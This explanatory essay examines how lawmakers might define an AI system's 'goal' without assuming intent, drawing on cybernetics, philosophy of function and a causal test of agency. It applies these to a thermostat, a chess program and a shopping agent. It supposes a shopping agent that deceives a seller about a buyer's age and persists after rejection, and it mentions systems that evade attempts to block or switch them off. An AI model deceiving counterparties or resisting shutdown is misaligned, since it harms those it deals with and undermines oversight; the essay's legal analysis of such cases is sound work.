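# Defining "goal" for AI systems without presupposing intent or self-awareness, and why it matters for regulation

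## Why lawyers need a definition of "goal"

The goal of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the outcome its behaviour is directed at, such as checkmate for a chess program or a completed order for a program that shops online. Computer scientists have long used the word to explain what AI is, and lawmakers have copied them, though they usually write "objectives". *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collects one hundred definitions of AI from regulations, legislation, national strategies and international agreements. A third of them describe AI as pursuing objectives, wording that Weitzel considers often too broad to mean anything. A person who has a goal normally intends to reach it and is aware of doing so. It is unclear whether a machine can do either, so a law that mentions the goals of machines needs a definition of the word that applies to them.

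In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that anyone could easily define "goal". *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) later repeated part of his argument as a reason to think existing definitions of AI are too vague for law.

### Scherer's argument

Scherer wanted a new US agency to certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would enjoy limited liability for harm, and those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault. A scheme like that has to state which products are AI systems. Scherer went through the definitions on offer and found those that rest on goals unhelpful, for reasons that come to four claims:

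1. The most widely used definitions of AI rest on machines that work to achieve goals.
2. In ordinary speech, a goal is an intention.
3. The question whether machines are capable of intent belongs to metaphysics more than to law or science.
4. It is difficult to define "goal" without intent and self-awareness and still avoid covering too much.

He concluded that goals offer no clear route to a solid working definition of AI for regulation.

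He supported his claim about existing definitions with two examples. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's leading textbook, use the idea of a rational agent, which acts to bring about the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. McCarthy's definition doesn't mention intention, but it also leaves "goal" undefined. Elsewhere in the article, McCarthy describes planning programs, which work out a strategy from facts about the world and "a statement of a goal", so the goal is an input to the program. This is clear enough for planning programs but useless for a machine that receives no such statement.

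Scherer's evidence that a goal is an intention is fairly thin. It comes from two American dictionaries, both of which refer readers from "goal" to "intention" for synonyms. Merriam-Webster, which publishes one of them, also has a thesaurus entry for *goal* that gives goal, intention and seven other words the shared meaning "what one intends to accomplish or attain". That favours Scherer, since it defines a goal in terms of someone who intends. But the entry also distinguishes a goal, which suggests something that takes long effort to reach, from an intention, which is little more than what a person has in mind to do. The other dictionary, in a later edition reproduced on Wordnik, lists "intention" as a synonym but defines a goal as the object toward which an endeavor is directed. On that definition a goal is the thing aimed at, while "intention" can also refer to the state of mind of the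 person aiming. In people the two usually occur together, which would explain why speakers swap the words, but a dictionary can't settle whether they also occur together in machines.

The claim that intention-free definitions cover too much rests on one example. Scherer writes that if a goal is "an end or objective that can be articulated with specificity", then a simple stamping machine arguably has one, because anyone can state that its end is stamping. The example works against that definition, but the definition is weak. It requires only that somebody be able to put the end into words and places no condition on the machine, so even an umbrella would qualify. Scherer called the task "difficult", not impossible, so a definition that sets conditions the machine itself must meet could still avoid his objection.

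Scherer also objected to defining AI as "acting rationally". Chess programs and the computer opponents in video games try to achieve the best result within fixed rules, so they act rationally, but Scherer considered the programs of the time innocuous and saw no need to regulate them. The same definition would leave out systems that act irrationally, which may be dangerous because nobody can predict them. Schuett's example is a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. The car fails to achieve its goals, so a definition that requires success would exclude it. This objection applies to definitions that measure how well a machine reaches its goals. A definition of *having* a goal need not require success, since a bad chess player still has the goal of winning.

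Scherer eventually chose to "punt". He used "artificial intelligence" for machines that can perform tasks people would say require intelligence if a human performed them, and he called this definition "blissfully circular". It does no better with his own examples. People say that chess takes intelligence in a human player, so the definition covers the innocuous chess program, and on a strict reading it also covers a pocket calculator.

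Scherer also relied on machine goals later in the same article, where he explained why AI might be dangerous. He wrote that an AI's objectives depend on its initial programming, and that the system may keep working toward an objective even when the results are not what its programmers intended. His example, from Russell and Norvig, is a system built to minimise human suffering that finds that the surest method is to end the human race. To describe this danger, Scherer needed a notion of an objective that belongs to the machine and requires no human-like intention. His footnotes already specify that "autonomous", "learning" and "experience" imply no consciousness when he applies them to machines. He could have said the same of "goal", but he would then have had to explain what the word still meant.

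### Basic terms

In philosophy, an *intention* is the mental state of being committed to an act or outcome. *Legal intent* is the state of mind that a legal rule requires before someone is liable, and it can be broader than intention. A man who blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die, and a legal rule may accept that knowledge in place of purpose. *Self-awareness* is a system's awareness of itself and of what it is doing. Holding information about itself is not enough, since a phone does that when it displays its battery level.

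Two technical terms come from computer science. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action in each situation. "Heat below 19 degrees, stop above 21" is a policy. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes more preferred. Together with probabilities, it makes the phrase "best expected outcome" exact. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of the probability of the outcome times its utility:

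EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, and U(o) is the utility of o. If a win at chess has utility 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, an attacking move that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6. A safe move that always leads to a draw has an expected utility of 0.5, so a rational agent attacks. The calculation doesn't refer to intention or awareness. But someone has to supply the utilities, and the formula doesn't specify what would make them the machine's own preferences, rather than its programmer's preferences or a description that an observer finds useful.

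Lawyers judge definitions by whether they cover the right cases. Schuett calls a definition *over-inclusive* if it includes cases that do not need regulating, given the regulation's objective, and *under-inclusive* if it misses cases that do. He bases the rule against over-inclusion on the principle of proportionality, which in European Union law forbids measures that go further than necessary, and the rule against under-inclusion on the requirement that regulation be effective. He also says a definition should be precise and easy to apply using the information people typically have.

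Whether a definition has either fault depends on the law's purpose. A factory safety law should cover a stamping machine, but a law about the risks of AI has no reason to, and this mistake does happen in practice. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a task force that the New York City Council created in 2017 to examine the city's use of AI. The task force stalled over the scope of the term "automated decision systems", which one city agency thought broad enough to include simple calculations. Weitzel found that a quarter of the jurisdictions he surveyed use definitions that would count a sundial or a dollar-store calculator as AI, and that another third have no definition.

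How much the definition matters is open to dispute. IEET's *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, a commentary on Scherer's article, points out that governments regulate energy, medicine and transport although all three words are vague. It argues that legislatures should adopt vague and over-inclusive definitions and leave regulators to decide what deserves their attention. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands necessary and sufficient conditions, but it moves the difficulty to regulators, who still have to tell companies whether their products are covered.

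### Four test machines

Four machines make it easier to compare definitions of "goal". They range from one that almost nobody would say has a goal to one whose goals already matter in court.

Scherer gives the example of a *stamping machine*, a press that comes down at fixed intervals and marks whatever is beneath it. It comes down even when the metal sheet is missing. A good definition of "goal" should exclude this machine, or at least explain why stamping is the goal of the factory that runs the press and not of the press.

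A *thermostat* measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off to keep it near a set level. Unlike the press, it responds to whether it has achieved the result. It is the traditional hard case. In an essay summarised in Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition and asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. A definition can reasonably count thermostats as having goals or not, but it should give a reason. If it does count them, a law on AI will need a further condition to exclude them.

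The *chess program* looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best score. It can reach checkmate in ways its programmers never thought of. McCarthy observed that such programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, but this seems a poor reason to deny that winning is their goal. A good definition should count the chess program as having a goal, while allowing that a machine can have a goal and still need no regulation. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act exclude chess programs from the Act if they rely solely on minimax, a method that picks the move with the best result against the opponent's strongest replies.

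The *shopping agent* is a program built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A user asks for running shoes under a certain price, and the program searches shops, compares offers, logs in to the user's account and places an order. It is an *AI agent*, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a task with little human direction. Calling it an agent does not make it one in the legal sense, which means someone with authority to act for another person. A good definition of "goal" should help lawyers establish not only whether the system has a goal but which goal it has. That could be what the user asked for, what the developer wanted, what the training rewarded, or something else that nobody intended.

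Shopping agents of this kind are already in use. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that can log in to customers' accounts and place orders for them (InternetUA, *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ*, 2026, citing Reuters). A federal court in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026. An appeals court lifted the ban in August because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of the federal law against computer hacking. Its central point was that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The appeals court let its decision stand in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

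### Two legal uses for a definition

A legal definition of "goal" might help determine which systems a statute covers, as in the EU's AI Act, whose definition of an AI system includes the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain these objectives as goals. A definition might also supply the state of mind that a liability rule requires. Many rules make a person liable only for acting with a certain purpose or knowledge, and when a machine acts, there may be no human who had either. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without granting the system personhood or consciousness.

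These jobs require different things of a definition. To bring the shopping agent under a statute, it is enough that the agent pursues some goal. But suppose the agent gives a false age for its user in order to buy a restricted product, and the seller sues for fraud. The seller has to show that somebody meant to deceive. The question is then whether deceiving the seller was among the agent's goals at that moment, and it isn't enough to prove that the agent has goals in general, or even that its goal was to complete the purchase. The definition must therefore settle whether a step towards a goal is also a goal. The court in the Amazon case faced an easier question, because judges can decide whose act a login was without deciding what the agent's goal was.

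Mistakes in defining "goal" also have different consequences. If the term is too broad in a statute's definition of AI, the legislature can exclude the thermostat by adding other conditions, such as a certain method of computation or a risk of serious harm. Scherer's objection concerns scope, and it is strongest against a definition that relies on goals alone. A liability rule that equated having a goal with legal intent would lack such conditions, so a thermostat that overheats a room while keeping its faulty sensor at 20 degrees would meet the mental requirement for an intentional wrong. If the definition is very narrow, neither the machine nor any human might have the required state of mind, leaving an injured person without a claim unless the law offers one that needs no intent.

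Most research on machine goals bears on Scherer's claim that a definition without intent covers too much. Researchers have defined a goal as a state that a system steadily pursues and corrects its course towards, as what someone designed or trained the system to do, as whatever best predicts its behaviour, and as an internal state that guides its behaviour. None of these definitions starts from intention, and they sort the four machines differently. The claim that a goal is an intention depends on what intention and self-awareness add to a goal, and that is mostly a question for philosophers. The use of "objectives" in statutes shows how far legal definitions of AI rest on goals, and whether a definition with other conditions can still work if its notion of a goal is too broad. Whether a machine can have intent may be a metaphysical question, but courts can avoid it where liability doesn't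 require intent. Where liability does require intent, Gervais and Nay, among others, treat the question as one the law can answer for its own purposes.

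## Goals as steady pursuit corrected by feedback

A goal can be defined by behaviour alone, without mentioning intention. On this view, a system has a goal if it keeps moving towards some state and corrects its course when something pushes it away. The idea dates from the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

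### Purpose as error correction

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study machines and animals in the same way, by relating what goes into them to what comes out and ignoring their internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal. A goal was a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they made the idea more precise by adding negative feedback, which means that the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour:

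error = goal state − present state

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 has an error of 3 degrees, and it keeps the heating on until the error is gone. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour guided by this kind of error correction. Teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Error correction doesn't require that. A torpedo homing in on a ship responds to signals that reach it now, whether or not it eventually hits the ship.

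They did not consider every machine purposeful. They excluded the clock, which runs in an orderly way but towards no particular final condition, and the gun, which can serve someone's purpose but can also fire at random. They also excluded the roulette wheel, which its makers design to be purposeless. Scherer's stamping machine resembles the clock.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is inconsistent about whether purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also describes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably too fast for any nerve signal to correct. The inconsistency matters for software because a program can work out a complete plan and then carry it out without checking the results. If feedback is necessary, such a program has no goal while it carries out the plan,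 however good the plan is.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers replaced error correction with two properties that an observer can test for. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) attributes them to several writers of the 1940s and 1950s, including Gerd Sommerhoff, and to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who gave the fullest version. Behaviour is *persistent* if the system adjusts to disturbances and obstacles so that it still heads for the goal. It is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. The biologist E. S. Russell expressed the idea as "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it" in a 1945 text that appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*.

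Nagel's definition describes a system by the states of its parts. In a heated room, for example, state G could be a temperature of about 20 degrees. The temperature is steady while the room loses heat at 1 kilowatt and the heating supplies 1 kilowatt on average. Opening a window raises the loss to 2 kilowatts. Nagel calls this a primary variation, meaning a change in one part that would take the system out of G if everything else stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if its other parts then change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. Here the heating runs for twice as long and the room returns to 20 degrees.

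If the heating can supply at most 3 kilowatts, it can only make up for heat losses up to that figure. A system that can compensate for a wider range of variations is more strongly directed towards its goal, so goal-directedness comes in degrees.

A system can run a program without meeting this definition. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recounts Nagel's reply to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who had explained goal-directed processes by the programs that control them. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by a program in Mayr's sense but lacks persistence. A computer-controlled stamping machine fails to meet the definition for the same reason.

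### The marble in the bowl

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl in any direction rolls back to the bottom, and a pendulum returns to rest after a gust of wind. Both are persistent and plastic, but few people would say they have goals. Nagel worried that if such things counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless.

He therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent, meaning that any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps an engine's speed steady by controlling the flow of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms, so only the machine's construction links the two. In the bowl, by contrast, the laws of motion fix the force on the marble once its position is given.

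Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* rejects six readings of this condition. If it requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the local temperature changes the length of the band. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it. If the forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes a standard example of a goal-directed system, the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%. Nagel's revised version requires the system itself, not just natural law, to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. Bedau replies that a bowl with a marble in it does this too, because the marble stops returning if someone breaks the bowl.

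Bedau concluded that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anyone. If an animal had a similar organ for keeping its balance, or a person used the bowl to check that a table was level, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system. This criterion works for woodpeckers and steam engines, but it would be a poor basis for regulating AI. Scherer's example of a system that minimises suffering by ending the human race benefits nobody, so on Bedau's view it would apparently have no goal.

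The 1943 essay contains a simpler way to exclude the marble. Before defining purpose, Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside passive behaviour, in which the object supplies none of the energy itself. The marble and the simple pendulum are passive, since the push that displaces them provides the energy for their return. Tugby adds that neither is a negative feedback mechanism, which needs something like a sensor to detect a variable and adjust the output. Together these two requirements also exclude Bedau's more elaborate pendulums, which, unlike a thermostat, have no part that measures the error and uses it to control a supply of energy. But Rosenblueth and Wiener may not have wanted such a strict criterion. Tugby notes that in 1950 they gave a magnetic compass as an example of a purposeful system.

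### Two later versions

The biologist Daniel McShea accepts the marble as a weak case of goal-directedness. He explains persistence and plasticity by a larger structure, which he calls a field, that surrounds a smaller entity and directs it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, give the example of a sea turtle that finds its home beach by tracking the earth's magnetic field. Wherever the turtle drifts, the field redirects it. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to steer away from a dung pile, and they lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that the entity must also be partly free to wander, and that goal-directed behaviour arises when freedom and direction balance. A stamping machine has no such freedom, because its mechanism fixes every movement.

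For Babcock and McShea, a field can be almost anything that surrounds an entity and consistently influences it, including GPS signals, advertising and a person's own wants. This makes the theory hard to apply to software. A shopping agent's field might be the user's request or the websites it searches, and it is hard to find anything around a chess program that points it towards checkmate. But the theory does draw attention to where a machine's direction comes from, which resembles the question of whose login it was in the Amazon case.

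Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, defines what he calls an optimizing system. The definition has three elements:

- a *target set*, which is a small set of configurations that the system tends to reach
- a *basin of attraction*, which is the larger set of configurations from which it tends to reach them
- resistance to disturbance, meaning that the system still heads for the same target set if something changes its configuration along the way

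One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly reducing the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the answer is the same. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Nor is a capped bottle of water, because the target set is no smaller than the basin and a drop that escapes doesn't return.

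Like McShea, Flint accepts a ball in a valley as a weak case. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint also considers how easily a tiny change could give a system a different target. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the top, but no tiny change would make the ball roll there without the robot. He treats this *retargetability* as something to measure and does not include it in his definition. A lawmaker could include it in a legal definition, which would exclude the ball but not a thermostat, since turning the dial changes its target temperature.

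Flint applies his definition to whole systems and thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part does the optimizing. This helps with the stamping machine example. A factory with workers, spare parts and a supply of metal tends to produce stamped sheets even if a press breaks down, because the workers repair it. The press alone has no such tendency, so stamping is the factory's goal, not the press's.

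### Disturbing the four machines

The definition is easy to try on the four test machines. An observer chooses a possible goal, interferes with the machine's progress towards it, and sees whether the machine compensates.

| Machine | Possible goal | Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping machine | Stamped sheets | Someone moves the sheet aside | Comes down as before and marks nothing |
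| Thermostat | A room at 20 degrees | Someone opens a window | Heats for longer until the room is back at 20 |
| Chess program | Checkmate | The opponent makes an unexpected move | Calculates again from the new position |
| Shopping agent | An order for shoes under the price limit | The first shop sells out | Searches other shops, if it works properly |

The stamping machine fails the definition, but only for the goal in the table. If its motor has a regulator that adds power whenever the motor slows down, the machine meets the definition for the goal of keeping a constant speed, though still not for producing stamped sheets. Scherer's example therefore doesn't show that the definition covers every machine, but many simple machines will meet it for some goal.

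The thermostat passes only within narrow limits, because it has one means of reaching its goal and can do nothing about a heatwave. The chess program has many more means. If it loses its queen in the middle of a game, it keeps searching for the best route to checkmate. The shopping agent could face the widest variety of obstacles, such as a redesigned website, a failed payment or a seller's attempt to block it. Finding out how many of these a particular agent overcomes requires experiments.

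### Missing goals

A cat may wait for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse in it. Its goal is presumably to catch a mouse, but it gets no feedback from a mouse and has no way to succeed. A shopping agent is in the same position if its user asks for a shoe that nobody makes. Tugby finds this kind of objection as early as 1950, in the work of the philosopher Richard Taylor, and Israel Scheffler was among those who later developed it.

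A common reply is to define a goal by what the system would do in other circumstances. The cat is trying to catch a mouse if it would pounce on one that appeared. Scheffler's example is a dog that paws at the door of a cave and would leave if the door opened. Tugby takes from Nissen the objection that the dog may feel the freezing air when the door opens and decide to stay, although its goal was to get out. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" would make the definition circular. Tugby also suspects that the dog's goal is what makes it true that the dog would leave.

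These difficulties are less serious for software than for dogs. Testers can copy a shopping agent, restore it to the same state many times, and see whether it buys the shoes when they are in stock. Testers still have to choose which circumstances to try, and an agent may behave differently in a test than in use. But testers can describe their results without mentioning goals, which avoids the circularity.

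Another reply, which Tugby attributes to Adams, is that the system contains a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial, and uses that instead of signals from the goal to correct its behaviour. This solves the problem of the empty mousehole. But then behaviour alone can't establish what the goal is, and we also need to explain what makes an internal state a representation.

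### Several goals for one behaviour

Tugby describes a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby may want milk, play or a cuddle, and his crying fits all three. If a goal is only a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits several goals equally well, there is no fact for the parents to discover about which goal the baby has.

Further disturbances can narrow the choice of possible goals. If a lamp is placed next to the thermostat's sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold, so the thermostat is keeping the sensor's reading at 20 degrees rather than the room. To test the shopping agent, someone could build a fake shop that displays a confirmation page but records no order. If the agent can see that the order is missing and stops anyway, its goal is closer to reaching a confirmation page than to ordering shoes. Such tests can only decide between goals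 that an observer has thought of, which is one reason some researchers define goals by the observer's best predictions.

The same method can separate a goal from a side effect. The man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance kills the passengers as a side effect, because he would not have gone looking for them if they had missed the flight. Steps towards a goal are harder to classify. Suppose the shopping agent gives a false age, the seller rejects it, and the agent tries another false age. Because the agent persists, deceiving the seller is a temporary goal by this definition, even if the agent would have given up the deception had it found a shop that didn't ask for an age. A court could rarely establish this from a single purchase. It would need logs of repeated attempts or a copy of the agent to test.

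### Goals pursued badly

Feedback does not guarantee success. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but overcorrects, swinging further each time until it misses. They compare it to a patient with cerebellar disease whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. If persistence required success, the machine and the patient would have no goal, and neither would Schuett's self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. According to Bedau, supporters of the definition therefore require only that a system approach its goal or oscillate around it. This still excludes the machine with the growing swings, unless it can follow the light under easier conditions.

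A system can also reliably reach the wrong result. If a fault makes a thermostat hold the room at 30 degrees when its dial is set to 20, its behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to 30 degrees. Bedau considers it a defect of the theory that it would treat a faulty system as directed at the wrong goal, but for a regulator this might be an advantage. According to Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener argued in 1950 that a machine's goal can differ from what its designer intended, as when a weapon persistently kills people who were not its intended targets. But behaviour alone cannot show that holding the room at 30 degrees is a fault, because that depends on what someone designed or set the thermostat to do.

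### What the definition covers

This definition partly answers Scherer. It mentions neither intention nor self-awareness, and it excludes umbrellas, clocks and the stamping of a stamping machine. It still covers thermostats and the governors of steam engines, and Flint's version also covers trees, which grow back after losing a branch. A law could require a minimum degree of persistence, but it is unclear how to compare disturbances as different as an open window and a sold-out shoe on one scale. It might be more practical to specify which disturbances matter, because a system that gets around attempts to block it or switch it off is a greater concern than one that copes with draughts.

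The definition also excludes some AI systems. Flint gives the example of a neural network that identifies faces in images. He classes it as an AI system but not as an optimizing system, because it produces an answer for each image without steering anything towards a target. A law that defined AI by steady pursuit alone would cover thermostats but not face recognition.

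## Goals as what a system was designed, selected or trained to do

Some definitions base a system's goal on how the system came to exist, because behaviour alone cannot show that a thermostat is faulty. The goal is what someone designed the system to do, what natural selection favoured it for doing, or what its training rewarded. These definitions do not require the machine to have intentions, and they can assign a goal to a machine that never reaches it.

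### Wright's formula

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a general definition of this kind in 1973, for functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), it has two parts. The function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

*Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers. Manufacturers put them on cars because they remove water, so removing water is their function. Wipers also squeak, but squeaking is not their function because manufacturers don't fit them for that reason.

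Functions are not quite the same as goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because only behaviour and processes have goals. For behaviour, function and goal usually coincide. Wright's exception was freshwater plankton that swim up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the goal of their swimming is to stay at a steady level of light. Wright took its function to be a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the function is more likely something else linked to light, such as avoiding predators. On either account, plankton following artificial light could meet the goal without fulfilling the function.

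Wright's formula works badly for the stamping machine. The machine is in the factory because it stamps metal, and the metal is stamped because the machine is there. Under the formula, stamping is therefore the machine's function, and since the machine does the stamping, it could also be the machine's goal. The formula gives the umbrella a function in the same way.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse found a worse problem with Wright's formula. He imagined a scientist working with a laser that gets chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, as otherwise the scientist would have mended it, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. The formula therefore implies, absurdly, that the function of the leak is to release gas. Similarly, a software bug may survive because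 it suppresses the error reports that would have led a programmer to fix it.

### Millikan's version

The usual reply is to require a history of copying and selection. Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition of what she calls a *proper function*. An item has the proper function F if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, and it exists because they did.
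2. It is the product of something that itself has the function F and that normally performs F by making items like this one. Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function.

Hearts meet the first condition because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce. The leak doesn't meet it because it is not a copy of earlier leaks. Under this definition, a thing can also have a function it fails to perform. A can opener that cannot open cans still has the function of opening them, and by the same reasoning Schuett's self-driving car keeps its function even though it fails to recognise pedestrians.

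One objection is that William Harvey, a seventeenth-century physician, knew what the heart was for long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition describes what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Similarly, water was H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. This is a good reply in philosophy but less helpful in law, where people have to apply a definition using the information they have.

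A stranger objection concerns an exact double of a person, formed by chance when scattered molecules collide. Its heart pumps blood but is not a copy of anything, so on Millikan's definition it has no proper function. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She adds that nothing so complicated has ever arisen by accident. In the real world, complicated goal-directed behaviour is therefore reliable evidence of the history her definition requires.

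This reply does not address a regulator's concern. An accidental double of a shopping agent would place the same orders and do the same damage, so a regulator would have no reason to exempt it. Nobody expects software to assemble itself by chance, but a model's history could well be unknown. If several people alter a model and pass it on without keeping records, a regulator may not be able to find out what its training rewarded.

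Training also differs from natural selection because it usually adjusts one model many times instead of choosing among many copies. Some philosophers have extended the theory to similar cases in biology, such as the antibodies an immune system develops during an animal's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson replaced differential reproduction with "differential retention", in which some traits last within a single lifetime because of what they do. Training fits this description fairly well, since it keeps the changes that raise a model's score.

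### A test of whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the question of origin one that an experiment can test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes a rock that may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit qualifies, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

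Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

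The mouse should therefore go right, but its policy depends on what its actions lead to. If an experimenter reduces the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It also goes left if the probability of cheese on the right is unchanged but the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four.

A second step separates goals from means. An outcome is something the mouse values for its own sake if the policy meets two conditions:

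1. It still responds to changes in how the outcome comes about after the experimenter has cut off all the outcome's further effects.
2. It stops responding once the mouse's choice has no effects at all.

The cheese passes the test but the mouse's position does not, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position made no difference to its chance of getting the cheese.

The causal test can classify the shopping agent's deception about age more precisely than the definition by persistence, which counted it as a temporary goal. Suppose the shop stops checking ages, so that the seller's beliefs no longer affect the sale. If the agent then stops adjusting its answers to what the seller will believe, deceiving the seller was only a means. A legal rule might still treat deception as a means in the same way as deception for its own sake.

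Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to a thermostat. In steps, the test is as follows:

1. Note the policy, which is to switch the heater on when the room is too cold.
2. Rewire the heater so that it cools the room.
3. Watch the thermostat. It still switches the heater on in a cold room, which makes the room colder. The thermostat on its own is not an agent.
4. Imagine that the designers had known about the rewired heater. They would probably have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with its creation process* is an agent.

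The thermostat compensated for an open window because the window changed only the room's temperature. Rewiring the heater changes the effect of the thermostat's actions, and only the designers can respond to that.

The result is similar for a program that has learned a game by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). If someone swaps the left and right buttons after training, the program keeps pressing the old ones, but if the swap comes before training, it learns a policy suited to the new ones. The training process is therefore an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

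The other test machines can go through the same experiment:

| Machine | Change | Machine alone | With its creation process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping machine | Coming down no longer marks metal | Comes down as before | Engineers would have built another press |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | Keeps the same policy | Designers would have reversed the policy |
| Chess program | Knights move differently | Calculates new moves only if someone gives it the new rule | Programmers would have written the new rule in |
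| Shopping agent | The "buy" button only saves an item to a list | May read the shop's notice and find another button | Training would have produced another policy |

Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell people, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different consequences. A shopping agent can read ordinary language too. If it adapts to the notice without further training, it passes the test by itself, at least for changes it can read about. Its goals then don't belong only to the people who made it.

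The definition excludes the stamping machine if the test covers only the machine, but probably not if the test includes the engineers. A law based on this definition would have to state what counts as part of the system. The choice of what to measure also matters, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the analysis omits the real goal, their method labels one of its causes as the goal. An investigator who recorded confirmation pages but not orders might conclude that the shopping agent wanted confirmation pages.

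Even so, the test can reveal hidden aims. One proposal for stopping content recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views was to reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from past data on users. A change in how people react to content then changes the model's predictions, which in turn change the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

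### When training does not settle the goal

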